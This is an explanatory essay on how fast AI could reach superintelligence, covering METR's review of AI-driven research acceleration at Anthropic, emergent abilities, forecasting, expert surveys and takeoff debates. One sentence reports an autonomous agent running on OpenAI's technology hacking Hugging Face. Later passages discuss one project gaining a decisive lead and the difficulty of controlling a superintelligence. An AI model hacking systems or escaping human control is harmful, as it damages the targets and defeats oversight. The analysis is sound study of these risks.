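Genewein and colleagues estimate how quickly the inputs to AI are growing now. They use effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for better algorithms, so that doubling efficiency counts as doubling hardware. Each dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computing power every year, companies spend about 2.5 times as much on it, and algorithms need about a third as much of it to reach the same performance. Multiplying these gives

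1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25,

which Genewein and colleagues round down to tenfold a year. They regard this as conservative, since some recent estimates put the gain from algorithms alone at sixfold a year. At tenfold, effective compute grows a thousandfold in three years and ten-billionfold in a decade.

This is very fast, but it isn't an explosion in the growth model's sense, because a quantity that grows tenfold every year has a constant growth rate. The trend has been fairly steady for about ten years, and people did nearly all the research for most of that time, so it shows how much progress is possible without recursive self-improvement.

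Spending on chips can't keep growing 2.5-fold every year. If it started at $100 billion this year, it would pass the output of the whole world economy within eight years. Genewein and colleagues therefore also consider what happens if spending stops growing. Better hardware and algorithms would still cut the computing cost of a fixed AI workload by three quarters each year.

### What METR found at Anthropic

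Recursive self-improvement should show up first inside the companies that build AI. Between August and October 2026, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks looking for it at Anthropic. Its researchers interviewed about 15 employees and saw internal data normally closed to outsiders, including benchmark scores of unreleased models, training compute, staff numbers and surveys of how much AI helped each team. METR takes no payment for such work, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, though AI companies give it free access to their models.

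METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) relies publicly on an index that combines the scores of Anthropic's models on many benchmarks. According to an extract in Zvi Mowshowitz's post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR judged overall that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, although its researchers would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3.

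They were confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports their tentative estimate that AI assistance accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. If the pace rose from 1 to 2, AI contributed about 0.8 of the increase and everything else about 0.2.

Lorica notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other laboratories are included. The index has no natural unit, so stretching its upper end would make the acceleration look larger and compressing it would make it look smaller. Most of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers, the kind AI already does best.

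Employees reported a much larger effect on their own work. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, those who used the company's most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. The company as a whole moved only about twice as fast. People may overestimate how much AI helps them, and METR found the self-reports hard to interpret. But bottlenecks could also explain the gap. If AI does 55 per cent of the work 12 times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole takes about half as long. Doing that 55 per cent instantly would make the whole only about 2.2 times as fast, so any further acceleration would have to come from the other 45 per cent.

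METR saw no significant bottleneck that would stop further progress within the next 12 months, but it changed its mind about individual bottlenecks several times as more information came in, and was not confident in the result. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, though METR says much of the redacted material had more than one plausible interpretation. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), arguing that the details were commercially sensitive and risked giving other companies a roadmap for going faster. He also agreed with many of METR's conclusions. His argument is reasonable, but the redactions prevent outsiders from checking METR's reasoning.

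Anthropic had been more cautious in public. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the company acknowledged a large speed-up from AI in its August risk report but put it at less than double. In the private version, which METR read, the central estimate was slightly under two. Anthropic suspected that this estimate was too high rather than too low, but thought the true figure might well be above two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in that version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the mid-July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

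Anthropic's safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, also has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted in Mowshowitz's post, read the assessment and the policy and thought Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold already. In the statement of 5 November, as reproduced by ETV Bharat, McCandlish did not take a position on this but promised that the company would publish its own analysis within weeks, including where it stood against the policy.

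A doubled pace makes a slow takeoff less likely, but it doesn't show whether r is above one. That's because r describes what happens after AI takes over the research, and people still direct it at Anthropic. One year of data also can't show whether the pace will keep doubling. If it doubled once and then stayed there, three years would bring six years' worth of progress at the old rate. If it doubled again in each of the next two years, three years would bring 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 years' worth.

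### When speed affects possibility

If progress is slow enough, time or resources may run out before it produces superintelligence. With r at 0.5 and a first doubling of one month, five doublings of efficiency take 31 months, while twenty take 87,000 years. Software improvements alone, on a fixed stock of chips, could therefore reach superintelligence if it is five doublings beyond human-level AI, but not if it is twenty. Nobody knows which figure is closer, because nobody knows how efficiency translates into intelligence across virtually all tasks.

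A long takeoff also leaves more time for one of Chalmers's defeaters, such as a war or a ban, to interrupt it. That makes it less likely that anyone will build a superintelligence, but doesn't affect whether building one is possible.

The two questions are most closely linked for someone who thinks that recursive self-improvement is the only way past the human level. Suppose this person gives the process a 60 per cent chance of working, then learns that the gains halve with every round, as in the series that levels off at 21 per cent. If that lowers their estimate to 10 per cent, their estimate for superintelligence also falls from 60 to 10 per cent. Someone else might give self-improvement the same chances but also give some other route an independent 50 per cent chance of working. Their estimate for superintelligence would fall only from 80 per cent (1 − 0.4 × 0.5) to 55 per cent (1 − 0.9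 × 0.5).

Self-improvement may not be the only route. Human researchers have kept up steady progress for years, and a large organisation of fast copies wouldn't need any member to design a better successor. The organisation's cost matters more. If the computing cost of a fixed workload keeps falling by three quarters each year, as Genewein and colleagues suppose, then work that needs $1 billion of computing today would need about $244,000 in six years and less than $1,000 in ten. That fall could continue even if the feedback loop stalled, as long as people kept improving chips and algorithms at the present rate.

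## Whether there would be warning

People could be surprised by a slow transition to superintelligence, or could forecast a fast one years ahead. Warning requires someone who can predict what the next machines will do, and enough other people who believe the prediction in time.

### Abilities that seemed to appear from nowhere

As companies train language models with more computing power, the models' average error in predicting the next word falls smoothly. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* that particular abilities can behave differently. They called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. On a test of short sums, such as adding three-digit numbers, versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero until training reached about 2 × 10²² operations,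 and then their scores rose sharply. Google's LaMDA models needed about 10²³. The 2022 paper's appendix lists 137 such abilities, according to the survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025).

A task that one model fails at may still be possible for a larger model of the same design. Even the largest GPT-3 model did no better than guessing on a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suspected that the model's design was the cause and suggested a different one. Google later trained a much larger model with essentially the same design as GPT-3, and it did better than guessing.

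Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in 2023, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, that the sharp jumps came mostly from how researchers marked the answers. If an answer has L steps and a model gets each step right with probability p, it gets the whole answer right with probability roughly p^L, since errors are approximately independent. All-or-nothing marking can therefore make a steady rise in p look like a sudden jump.

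| Chance of getting each step right | Whole answer right, 10 steps | Whole answer right, 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 11% | practically 0% |
| 90% | 35% | 0.003% |
| 95% | 60% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

Schaeffer and colleagues re-marked GPT-3's sums by counting wrong digits, and the jump in scores became a smooth rise. They also used more test questions, because a model that is right once in a thousand tries will usually score zero on a hundred questions. With enough questions, even the small models scored slightly better than chance. More than 92 per cent of the emergent abilities that researchers had claimed on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under two ways of marking, both all-or-nothing.

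Wei and colleagues had partly anticipated this. They noted that exact-match marking could hide gradual improvement, and that a smoother measure improved even while scores stayed near zero. But they couldn't use the smoother measure to predict when the scores would rise sharply.

The reply is right about much of the evidence but only partly reassuring. Much real work is also all-or-nothing. A proof with one false step, for example, is invalid. As the right-hand column shows, a machine whose success rate on each step rose from 95 to 99.9 per cent would go from failing almost every hundred-step project to finishing nine in ten. An employer who looked only at finished projects would not see this coming, although someone who measured single steps would.

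### What researchers can now predict

Some sudden jumps in ability remain when researchers score models on a continuous scale. For *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), Zhao, Qin and colleagues trained hundreds of copies of small models that differed only in their random starting points and the order of their training data. The models learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits, and the researchers tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes the copies fell into two groups, one that mostly succeeded and one that mostly failed, and the split remained under a continuous measure of error. The share of successful copies rose gradually with model size. A company usually trains its largest model only once, so it may see a sudden jump where training a hundred copies at each size would have revealed a gradual rise in the chance of success.

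When a model acquires an ability during training also varies. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, studied ten copies of a small language model at each of five sizes. All the copies at the two largest sizes learned to continue a repeated sequence of numbers, but some of the smaller ones never did. Larger models learned it earlier on average. The ability arrived abruptly, when the model learned which earlier words to attend to. The researchers transplanted those attention patterns into a version saved just before the jump, and that version gained most of the ability at once.

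If an ability depends on a component that forms first, the component can serve as a warning. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, tested this in 30 small models of identical design. The formation of a simpler component predicted almost perfectly the order in which the models would learn to continue repeated patterns, typically about 15 per cent of the training run ahead. Howe then built an artificial language in which the component was useful for its own sake, and prevented the later ability from developing. Forecasting from the component alone gave a false alarm in all ten runs, though a rule that combined several signals gave none. Such forecasts require knowing the mechanism beforehand, and nobody knows which components a model would need to invent new scientific concepts.

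Forecasts made before training are harder. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tests from an earlier study and found that scores on only 18 of them, or 39 per cent, improved predictably as the models' general error fell. On the others, scores were noisy, showed no trend, got worse or jumped suddenly. The same test could even show a clean trend in one study and a rise and fall in another that had set it up differently. The 39 per cent comes from one set of experiments, so it isn't a general success rate for forecasters, but it is a good reason to check each trend before relying on it.

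Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, had more success with a different question, how high a model can score with a given amount of training computation. They drew a curve that 98 per cent of existing models fell below and checked it against models released over the following months. On four of six tests, the share of newer models below the curve stayed within two percentage points of 98. In advanced mathematics, newer models repeatedly scored above it. The check also covered only amounts of computation that earlier models had already used, so it doesn't show how high a model trained with more computation than any before could score.

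A third approach is to look for partial competence. Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, gave models an expert's written solution and measured how well they predicted each next word. A model that can't yet solve a problem may still recognise the right steps. Using measurements from early in training, the method forecast scores after up to 18 times as much computation, with about half the error of other methods. But it needs an expert's solution, so it can't be used on problems that no expert can solve. Such forecasts may therefore become harder to make just as machines surpass the best people.

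The breadth of superintelligence makes it easier to foresee than any single ability. If a thousand abilities arrive at independent random times, the total rises fairly smoothly, even though each arrival is a surprise. But the times may not be independent, because a system that could learn on the job as people do might acquire many missing abilities within weeks.

### Jumps in earlier technologies

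Grace (2020) reported on a study of 38 technological trends by the research group AI Impacts. The researchers extended each past trend, usually as a straight line or an exponential curve, and measured how many years ahead of the trend each new record was. Ten events were clearly more than a hundred years ahead, and five were clearly between ten and a hundred years ahead. Another 48 seemed to be at least ten years ahead, but the earlier trends were too unclear to confirm this. The most famous of the ten is the atomic bomb. Over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from half as powerful as TNT to twice as powerful, weight for weight. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT.

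Some of these jumps were foreseeable. Aeroplanes got steadily faster after 1903 but couldn't set a transatlantic record until they could fly about 1,600 miles without stopping. When they did in 1919, they crossed at about four times the speed of the fastest liner. Long-range missiles later overtook aeroplanes in the same way, and Grace thinks that someone who followed the progress of rockets could plausibly have predicted it. AI could make a similar jump if it lacked only one ability that most work requires, was already far better than people at the rest, and then gained the missing one.

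Whether something counts as a jump also depends on the growth curve it is compared with. The steamship *Great Eastern*, launched in 1858, was about 400 years ahead of the trend in ship size if one expects linear or exponential growth. But ship sizes had been growing faster than exponentially, and compared with that curve the ship was only 11 to 13 years ahead.

On average, a trend had a large jump about once in a thousand years, but such jumps made up about 14 per cent of all progress. If the passage to superintelligence took five years, the yearly rate would imply a 0.5 per cent chance of a large jump during that time. Measuring the passage by the amount of progress instead of years puts the chance nearer 14 per cent. The second method suits a fast-moving field better, but 14 per cent is probably too high because the researchers chose many of the trends after people suggested that they contained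 jumps.

The study is a weak guide to AI for two other reasons. Only two of its trends were about AI, in chess and image recognition, and neither had a substantial jump. Measuring jumps in years also makes them look small in a field that moves quickly. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, a two-year jump would be a hundredfold gain but fall well short of the study's ten-year threshold. In *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, AI Impacts finds no convincing argument that AI is more likely to jump than other technologies, but considers the question open.

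Grace also noticed that jumps tend to come with changes in the rate of progress. Fifteen of the trends sped up or slowed down sharply at some point, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a jump. If that pattern is real, a jump in AI would be a warning of faster progress to come.

One of the ten large jumps overturned a supposed limit. Superconductors are materials that carry electricity without resistance, and physicists took the theory to mean that none could work at more than about 30 degrees above absolute zero. In 1987 researchers found one that worked at more than 90 degrees above absolute zero.

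### Why people may not agree on the signs

In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2017) predicted that AGI would have no fire alarm, because every sign short of a working AGI would be open to dispute. In 1968 the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley asked students to complete a questionnaire in a room that slowly filled with smoke. Students who were alone reacted 75 per cent of the time, but those sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke reacted only 10 per cent of the time. Yudkowsky argues that people in such situations are less afraid of the fire than of looking foolish. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke is, but it makes leaving socially acceptable.

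The essay's historical examples are of people who were well placed to know and were still wrong. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and the brothers flew two years later. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90 per cent confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, and three years later he produced one. Only Fermi's mistake was about whether the thing could be done at all. Both examples are hand-picked, though, and other physicists foresaw the bomb. Leo Szilard had thought of a nuclear chain reaction in 1933, and in August 1939 he and Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt.

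Yudkowsky also explains why experts' experience is a poor guide. Researchers at the frontier are always working on things that are only just possible, so the work always feels hard, even when a student could repeat it five years later in a week. A reader's comment on the essay compares the wait to rolling a 20-sided die until it shows a 1. Before every roll, including the last, the expected number of rolls still to come is 20. The comparison is apt if progress depends on unpredictable insights, but less so if it depends on computing power, which people can measure and plan years ahead.

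Events since 2017 have mostly supported Yudkowsky. The essay imagined a late stage in which a flood of papers solved fundamental problems while sceptics pointed out that no AI could write a computer science paper or hold a sensible conversation. AI can now do both. Genewein and colleagues cite a paper on the Exponential Time Hypothesis under the name of the AI model Claude. Experts still disagree about how close superintelligence is. But Yudkowsky also expected people to be embarrassed to call AGI close until shortly before the end, whereas large companies now openly plan to build it within a decade.

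The prediction is also easy to satisfy, since everyone agrees on hardly any subject. Governments can prepare for a pandemic or a war while experts argue about how likely it is. A warning that convinced half the relevant officials would fall short of a fire alarm, but it would still be very useful.

### The singularity that may have arrived

In 2026, technology executives disagreed about whether the singularity had arrived. The Week reports that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, believes it has, in the sense that people can no longer keep up with how quickly AI improves itself. Elon Musk had said a few weeks earlier that it had arrived. In May, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had said that humanity was only in its "foothills". Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, dismissed such talk as made up.

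Part of the disagreement is over what "singularity" means. The scientist Gary Marcus complained that none of these executives had defined the term. He takes it to mean technological growth beyond human control and thinks it plainly hasn't happened, because people could still switch the machines off. Genewein and colleagues point out that only hyperbolic growth leads to a singularity in the mathematical sense, but people now use the word for any rapid takeoff. Altman and Marcus could therefore disagree about whether the singularity has arrived even if they agreed about every existing machine.

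They also interpret the same events differently. After an autonomous agent running on OpenAI's technology hacked the AI company Hugging Face, some people saw the first sign of an awakening machine. Riemer and Peter, the Sydney professors, saw a security failure at OpenAI. As with the smoke in the experiment, each interpretation is plausible enough for people to keep the one they started with.

The announcements themselves are poor evidence, because executives who sell AI have reasons to say that it is about to transform the world whether or not it is. Repeated announcements may also do harm if people learn to ignore them.

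Bostrom compares the singularity to falling into a black hole. A traveller who crosses the event horizon, the boundary beyond which nothing can return, notices nothing special at the time. Astronomers can still calculate where the boundary is from the black hole's mass. The nearest equivalent for AI would be a good measurement of whether progress will speed up once machines do the research, but existing estimates are too rough to settle that. Genewein and colleagues recommend tracking how much of AI research is automated, which they describe as a modest measure that could greatly improve forecasts.

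### Insiders and everyone else

Yudkowsky argues that the people who know most determine when a technology arrives, so the average researcher's knowledge is a poor guide to the date. In the last months before the first chain reaction, Fermi knew it was close, while most physicists outside the project had no idea. Yudkowsky thinks there is a substantial probability that AI will arrive the same way, with few outward signs until somebody has built it.

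AI companies are much less secretive than the Manhattan Project, but outsiders still see their work late and only in part. For example, when OpenAI's 722 mathematical manuscripts appeared, the public couldn't test the unreleased model behind them, and it can't see the evidence that Anthropic redacted from METR's assessment.

Suppose a company's researchers see clear signs of superintelligence eight months before it arrives, and the company releases each model six months after training it. If the public can see the signs only in released models, it gets two months' warning. If the signs appear only four months ahead, the researchers still get four months' warning, but the public finds out two months after superintelligence arrives. A six-month delay matters little in a takeoff that lasts twenty years.

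Existing commitments shorten this delay only somewhat. If Anthropic announces that it has crossed one of its policy's thresholds for accelerating research, outsiders learn the company's judgement but not necessarily the evidence for it. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish a report when they release a powerful new model. They must also send a state office summaries of the catastrophic risks they find in models they use internally, but the public has no right to see those summaries. Officials might therefore get a warning that voters and rival companies would not.

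Insiders could be surprised too. They know their own company's unreleased models but not its rivals', and they face the same random jumps in training as anyone else. They may also be reluctant to be the first to point out warning signs.

### What the absence of signs implies

Whether people get warning of a superintelligence depends on what they measure, publish and believe, none of which changes what a machine can do. The same superintelligence could follow an unpredicted jump or a steady rise that people had tracked, and it could appear in public or in secret.

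For the same reason, a lack of agreed signs is very weak evidence that superintelligence is impossible. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that it is attainable. If it isn't, she is certain to see no agreed sign this year. If it is, she still thinks there is a 95 per cent chance of seeing none, because it may be decades away or the signs may be disputed. After a year without an agreed sign, her probability should fall to about 49 per cent. A false alarm should move her just as little. If Altman and Musk turn out to have spoken too soon, she will have good reason to distrust their sense of timing, but hardly any to think that nobody can ever build such a machine.

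## How experts pair the answers, and what each pair implies for risk

Researchers have polled AI experts since the 1970s about when human-level AI will arrive. In some later surveys, they also asked how soon superintelligence would follow. The results roughly show how experts combine their views on whether superintelligence is possible and how quickly it would arrive.

### What the surveys asked

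In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom invited 549 people from four groups to fill in a short questionnaire, and 170 did (*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, 2016). They defined "high-level machine intelligence" as a machine that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. Respondents had to assume that such a machine would exist at some point, then give the probability that there would be machine intelligence that "greatly surpasses the performance of every human in most professions" within two years and within thirty years of that point. The table gives each group's median answers and the average probability it gave to high-level machine intelligence being "extremely bad" for humanity in the long run.

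| Group | Replies | Within 2 years | Within 30 years | "Extremely bad" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People at conferences on AGI | 72 of 111 | 15% | 90% | 24% |
| People at a conference on the philosophy of AI | 43 of 88 | 10% | 60% | 18% |
| Members of the Greek AI association | 26 of 250 | 5% | 55% | 6% |
| The most cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 5% | 50% | 8% |
| All | 170 of 549 | 10% | 75% | 18% |

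Participants in the AGI conferences, who are committed to building AGI, supplied 42 per cent of the replies and did much to raise the overall figure to 75 per cent. The most cited authors gave superintelligence within thirty years a 50 per cent chance. The groups that expected superintelligence soonest also tended to fear it most. But they gave higher probabilities for both periods, so the survey can't show whether people fear superintelligence because they think it would come suddenly or because they think it would come at all.

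Katja Grace and her colleagues put a similar question to machine learning researchers in 2016. According to Thorstad, the median answer was again 10 per cent for superintelligence within two years of human-level AI. They repeated the survey in 2023 with 2,778 researchers who had published at leading conferences and journals, 15 per cent of those they reached. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) gives medians of 10 per cent within two years and 60 per cent within thirty, though only 282 people received this question. So for more than a decade the typical respondent has thought superintelligence unlikely within two years of human-level AI, and at least as likely as not within thirty.

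In the 2023 question, the machines had to be "vastly better than humans at all professions", which could mean either vastly more capable or vastly cheaper. A machine that only matched human doctors, lawyers and engineers, but at a thousandth of the price, would qualify. Some of the 60 per cent may therefore reflect a cheap human-level machine, which most definitions wouldn't count as superintelligence unless its owner ran a great many copies.

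A different group of 299 respondents judged a version of the intelligence explosion argument, in which technological progress could become more than ten times as fast in under five years once AI does nearly all research. Of these respondents, 29 per cent thought the argument likely to be broadly correct, 24 per cent gave it about even odds, and 47 per cent thought it unlikely. The argument includes no claim about superintelligence, so someone could reject it and still expect superintelligence eventually.

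### Whether anyone asked about possibility alone

None of these questions isolates whether superintelligence is possible. A researcher who is sure that superintelligence will come fifty years after human-level AI should answer zero for both periods, and so should one who is sure it can never come. Respondents also had to assume that human-level AI would exist, which removes the step that many sceptics reject.

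The "never" box comes closest to a direct answer. When Müller and Bostrom asked for the year in which high-level machine intelligence would become 10 per cent likely, two of the 170 respondents ticked "never", which means they thought its probability would stay below 10 per cent forever. Seven ticked it for 50 per cent and 28 for 90 per cent. Oddly, nearly 18 per cent of respondents had agreed that no research method would ever contribute to building such a machine, so some probably ticked boxes without much thought.

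"Never" was a far more popular answer in 2006, at a conference for the fiftieth anniversary of AI research. Asked for the earliest date at which machines could simulate learning and "every other aspect of human intelligence", 50 of 123 participants said never. Both the people and the question were different, so the gap doesn't show that scepticism later collapsed. Someone may well think that a machine could do most jobs without simulating every aspect of a human mind.

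In October 2026 Cybernews polled 103 researchers who had contributed to papers on AI. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian news report, says that 3.9 per cent of them (four people) thought AGI could not be achieved. Even if the 103 were a random sample of AI researchers, the true share could be from about 2 to 10 per cent. In the same poll, 22.3 per cent thought AGI already existed, and 5.9 per cent thought superintelligence did. The poll also found that 26.2 per cent thought recursive self-improvement already existed, while 2.9 per cent said it would never happen.

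Doubts about present methods are much more common than doubts about possibility. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*, a French report on the same survey, says that 69.6 per cent of respondents thought superintelligence would require a breakthrough, compared with just over half for AGI. In an earlier survey of 475 people for the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, more than three-quarters doubted that scaling up the methods of the time would be enough for AGI (Fortune, 2025). A researcher who says that a breakthrough is necessary usually assumes that one is possible, although news stories sometimes present such results as experts rejecting AGI.

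### How far to trust the numbers

Most people who receive these surveys don't answer them. Grace's team ran its fourth round in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article, gives the response rate as 10 per cent, with 1,580 people in the final analysis. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies publish less than they used to. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* warns of the opposite bias, since people optimistic about AI may be more likely to work in the field.

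A low response rate doesn't have to distort the results. In 2023, researchers with more than a thousand citations were only 69 per cent as likely to reply as the average person contacted, but this made little difference on the one question AI Impacts checked. About 58 per cent of all respondents gave at least a 5 per cent chance to an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction, as did 59 per cent of the highly cited ones. Nobody has published a similar check for the superintelligence question.

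The effect of wording is more worrying. In 2023, some respondents estimated when unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, and others estimated the same for every occupation. An occupation consists of tasks, so the second date shouldn't be later than the first. But the combined forecasts reached 50 per cent in 2047 for tasks and in 2116 for occupations. In the 2024 round the dates were 2042 and 2098, still 56 years apart. Since wording can move an answer by half a century, the difference between 50 and 60 per cent on superintelligence means very little.

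The surveys show that few AI researchers think human-level AI is impossible, and that most respondents don't expect superintelligence to follow it almost immediately. They are much weaker evidence about whether these opinions are right. The reasons individual thinkers give are more useful for judging that.

### One project or the whole world

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson held the best-known debate about speed in 2008, on a blog they both wrote for. Both thought that machines would far surpass people. Yudkowsky expected that a single AI project would at some point improve so fast that it left everyone else behind within hours or weeks.

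Yudkowsky's main reason was recursion. People had improved their tools and knowledge but had never been able to redesign their own brains, whereas an AI could rewrite the part of itself that finds improvements. Yudkowsky compared this to the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in 1942. If each neutron leads on average to 0.9994 further neutrons, the reaction dies out. Fermi's team let the figure reach 1.0006, and that small increase was enough to make the reaction grow, doubling in intensity about every two minutes until somebody stopped it.

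Yudkowsky also argued from evolution that small improvements to a machine's design might produce enormous gains in what it could do. The brains of humans and chimpanzees have much the same design, and fairly small changes took our ancestors from simple tools to spacecraft.

Hanson agreed that growth could become extremely fast, but doubted it would be confined to one place. In his reading of economic history, growth had sped up abruptly at least twice, first with farming and then with industry. A third such change might make the world economy double in weeks or months. But farming and industry spread, and no single village or factory took over the world. Hanson thought intelligence depends less on a few deep insights than on a huge stock of particular knowledge and skills. In his view, no single project could build that stock alone, though it could buy or copy most of it from others.

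He also asked why earlier tools that help to make better tools had not led to a takeoff. *Superintelligence 6*, a guide for readers of Bostrom's book, mentions his example of Douglas Engelbart, a computer pioneer who proposed to build software that would help his team build better software. The guide adds its own calculation for Google. If the company makes its search engine 10 per cent faster to use, and its staff spend 0.5 per cent of their working hours searching, they save 0.05 per cent of their time, so the next improvement arrives 1.0005 times as fast. Almost everything else Google relies on comes from the rest of the world.

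That account fits ordinary companies well, but it depends on how much of a project's work its own product can do. The calculation would be very different for an AI company whose systems write most of its code and run many of its experiments. Events since 2008 have partly supported both sides. AI is now taking over AI research, as Yudkowsky expected, but this is happening at several large companies at about the same time, and they use chips, data and published ideas from all over the world.

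Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued for a gradual takeoff in his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*. He defined a takeoff as slow if the world economy doubles within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years means growing by about 19 per cent a year, while doubling at the present rate of about 3 per cent takes 23 years. Christiano's "slow" takeoff would therefore be the fastest economic change in history.

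Christiano argues that before anyone builds an extremely useful machine, someone will usually have built one that is slightly less useful. If intelligent machines are valuable, companies will invest heavily in the earlier versions too, and these will transform the economy before superintelligence arrives. He answers the comparison with chimpanzees by saying that evolution wasn't selecting apes for their ability to develop technology, so that ability could appear suddenly once other changes made it possible. AI companies aim directly at useful abilities, so they are less likely to overlook an easy way of getting them. This seems right about abilities that the companies can measure, though some abilities have appeared abruptly in training.

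### Pairs that leave one question open

Genewein and colleagues think AI is unlikely to plateau near the human level. They describe forces that could speed up or slow down progress beyond that point, but don't predict which will prevail. This is a sensible position because measurements of research automation are so uncertain.

Landgrebe and Smith, who hold that AGI is unattainable, need no view on takeoff.

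Thorstad objects to a claim about growth, although people often put him in the same camp because of it. He thinks it should be uncontroversial that what he calls the singularity hypothesis is false. That hypothesis requires a long period in which machine intelligence grows faster and faster, until machines are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. His example is a model of Bostrom's in which intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. He notes that growth of 2 per cent a year would take almost 350 years to multiply intelligence by a thousand. Such slow growth would not be an explosion, but it would still produce machines far more intelligent than people.

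Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who was then Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks human-level AI is possible but expects it to come gradually. Fortune reports his view that larger language models alone won't lead to it. He expects it to need different methods.

*AI Must Embrace Specialization* rejects the scale of general intelligence on which both questions seem to depend. Thorstad cites several philosophers and scientists who doubt that general intelligence is a coherent idea. If they are right, no single moment marks the start or end of a takeoff. A machine could surpass people at programming this year, at diplomacy in thirty years, and never at comforting a child. We would have to ask how soon machines would surpass people at each skill.

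AI could still be dangerous if this view is correct. One reader of *Superintelligence 6* commented that a machine could be dangerous without general intelligence if it were extremely good at one critical activity, such as warfare or financial trading, and could outwit the people who tried to stop it.

### The decisive lead

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom worried that one project might gain a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead large enough to let it dominate the world. Whether a lead becomes decisive depends on how long it is compared with the takeoff. If capability doubles every d months and the leading project is L months ahead, then it is

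2^(L/d)

times as capable as its nearest rival. With a six-month lead and a doubling every year, the leader is about 1.4 times as capable, which is useful but hardly grounds for world domination. If capability doubles every month, the same lead makes it 64 times as capable, and if it doubles every week, about 67 million times.

Past races give some idea of how long leads last. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb four years after the United States, and the United States launched a satellite less than four months after the Soviet Union. With leads of that length, a takeoff of a few days would almost certainly have a single winner, while one of several decades would probably have many participants. A takeoff of a year or two could have either outcome. To win, the leader would also have to use its advantage. The United States had the only atomic bombs for four years and did not conquer the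 world, though Bostrom thought a machine might have fewer reasons to hold back.

Bostrom considered a fast or moderate takeoff likely, because far more effort would go into improving AI once it reached the human level. *Superintelligence 6* divides this argument into ten steps and identifies the weakest as the one covering the period before the machine does most of the work. In that period, a project would have to grow until it rivalled the rest of the world in producing what it needed, and more interest and funding don't normally make a project grow that much. Hanson made much the same objection in his review of Bostrom's book.

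The case for not worrying can also depend on speed. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to extract the reasoning of guests on a popular technology podcast. One guest, LeCun, argued that breakthroughs will spread quickly through the industry, so nobody will keep a decisive lead, and that anyone targeted by a manipulative AI will have an assistant at least as intelligent to block it. Both premises are reasonable if progress is gradual and widely shared. But if one system improved a thousandfold in a month, other people's assistants would be too far behind to block it.

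Koçak and colleagues compared LeCun with Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks nobody could control a superintelligence forever. They agreed about what AI could already do, and both considered human extinction unacceptable. They disagreed about how fast AI capabilities would arrive and whether people could recover from failures.

### Catastrophe without a sudden rise

Yampolskiy's argument doesn't depend on superintelligence arriving suddenly. He says that permanent safety would mean running the most complicated software ever written for a century or more without a single serious fault, while the system keeps changing itself. A slow rise to superintelligence would therefore only delay such a fault.

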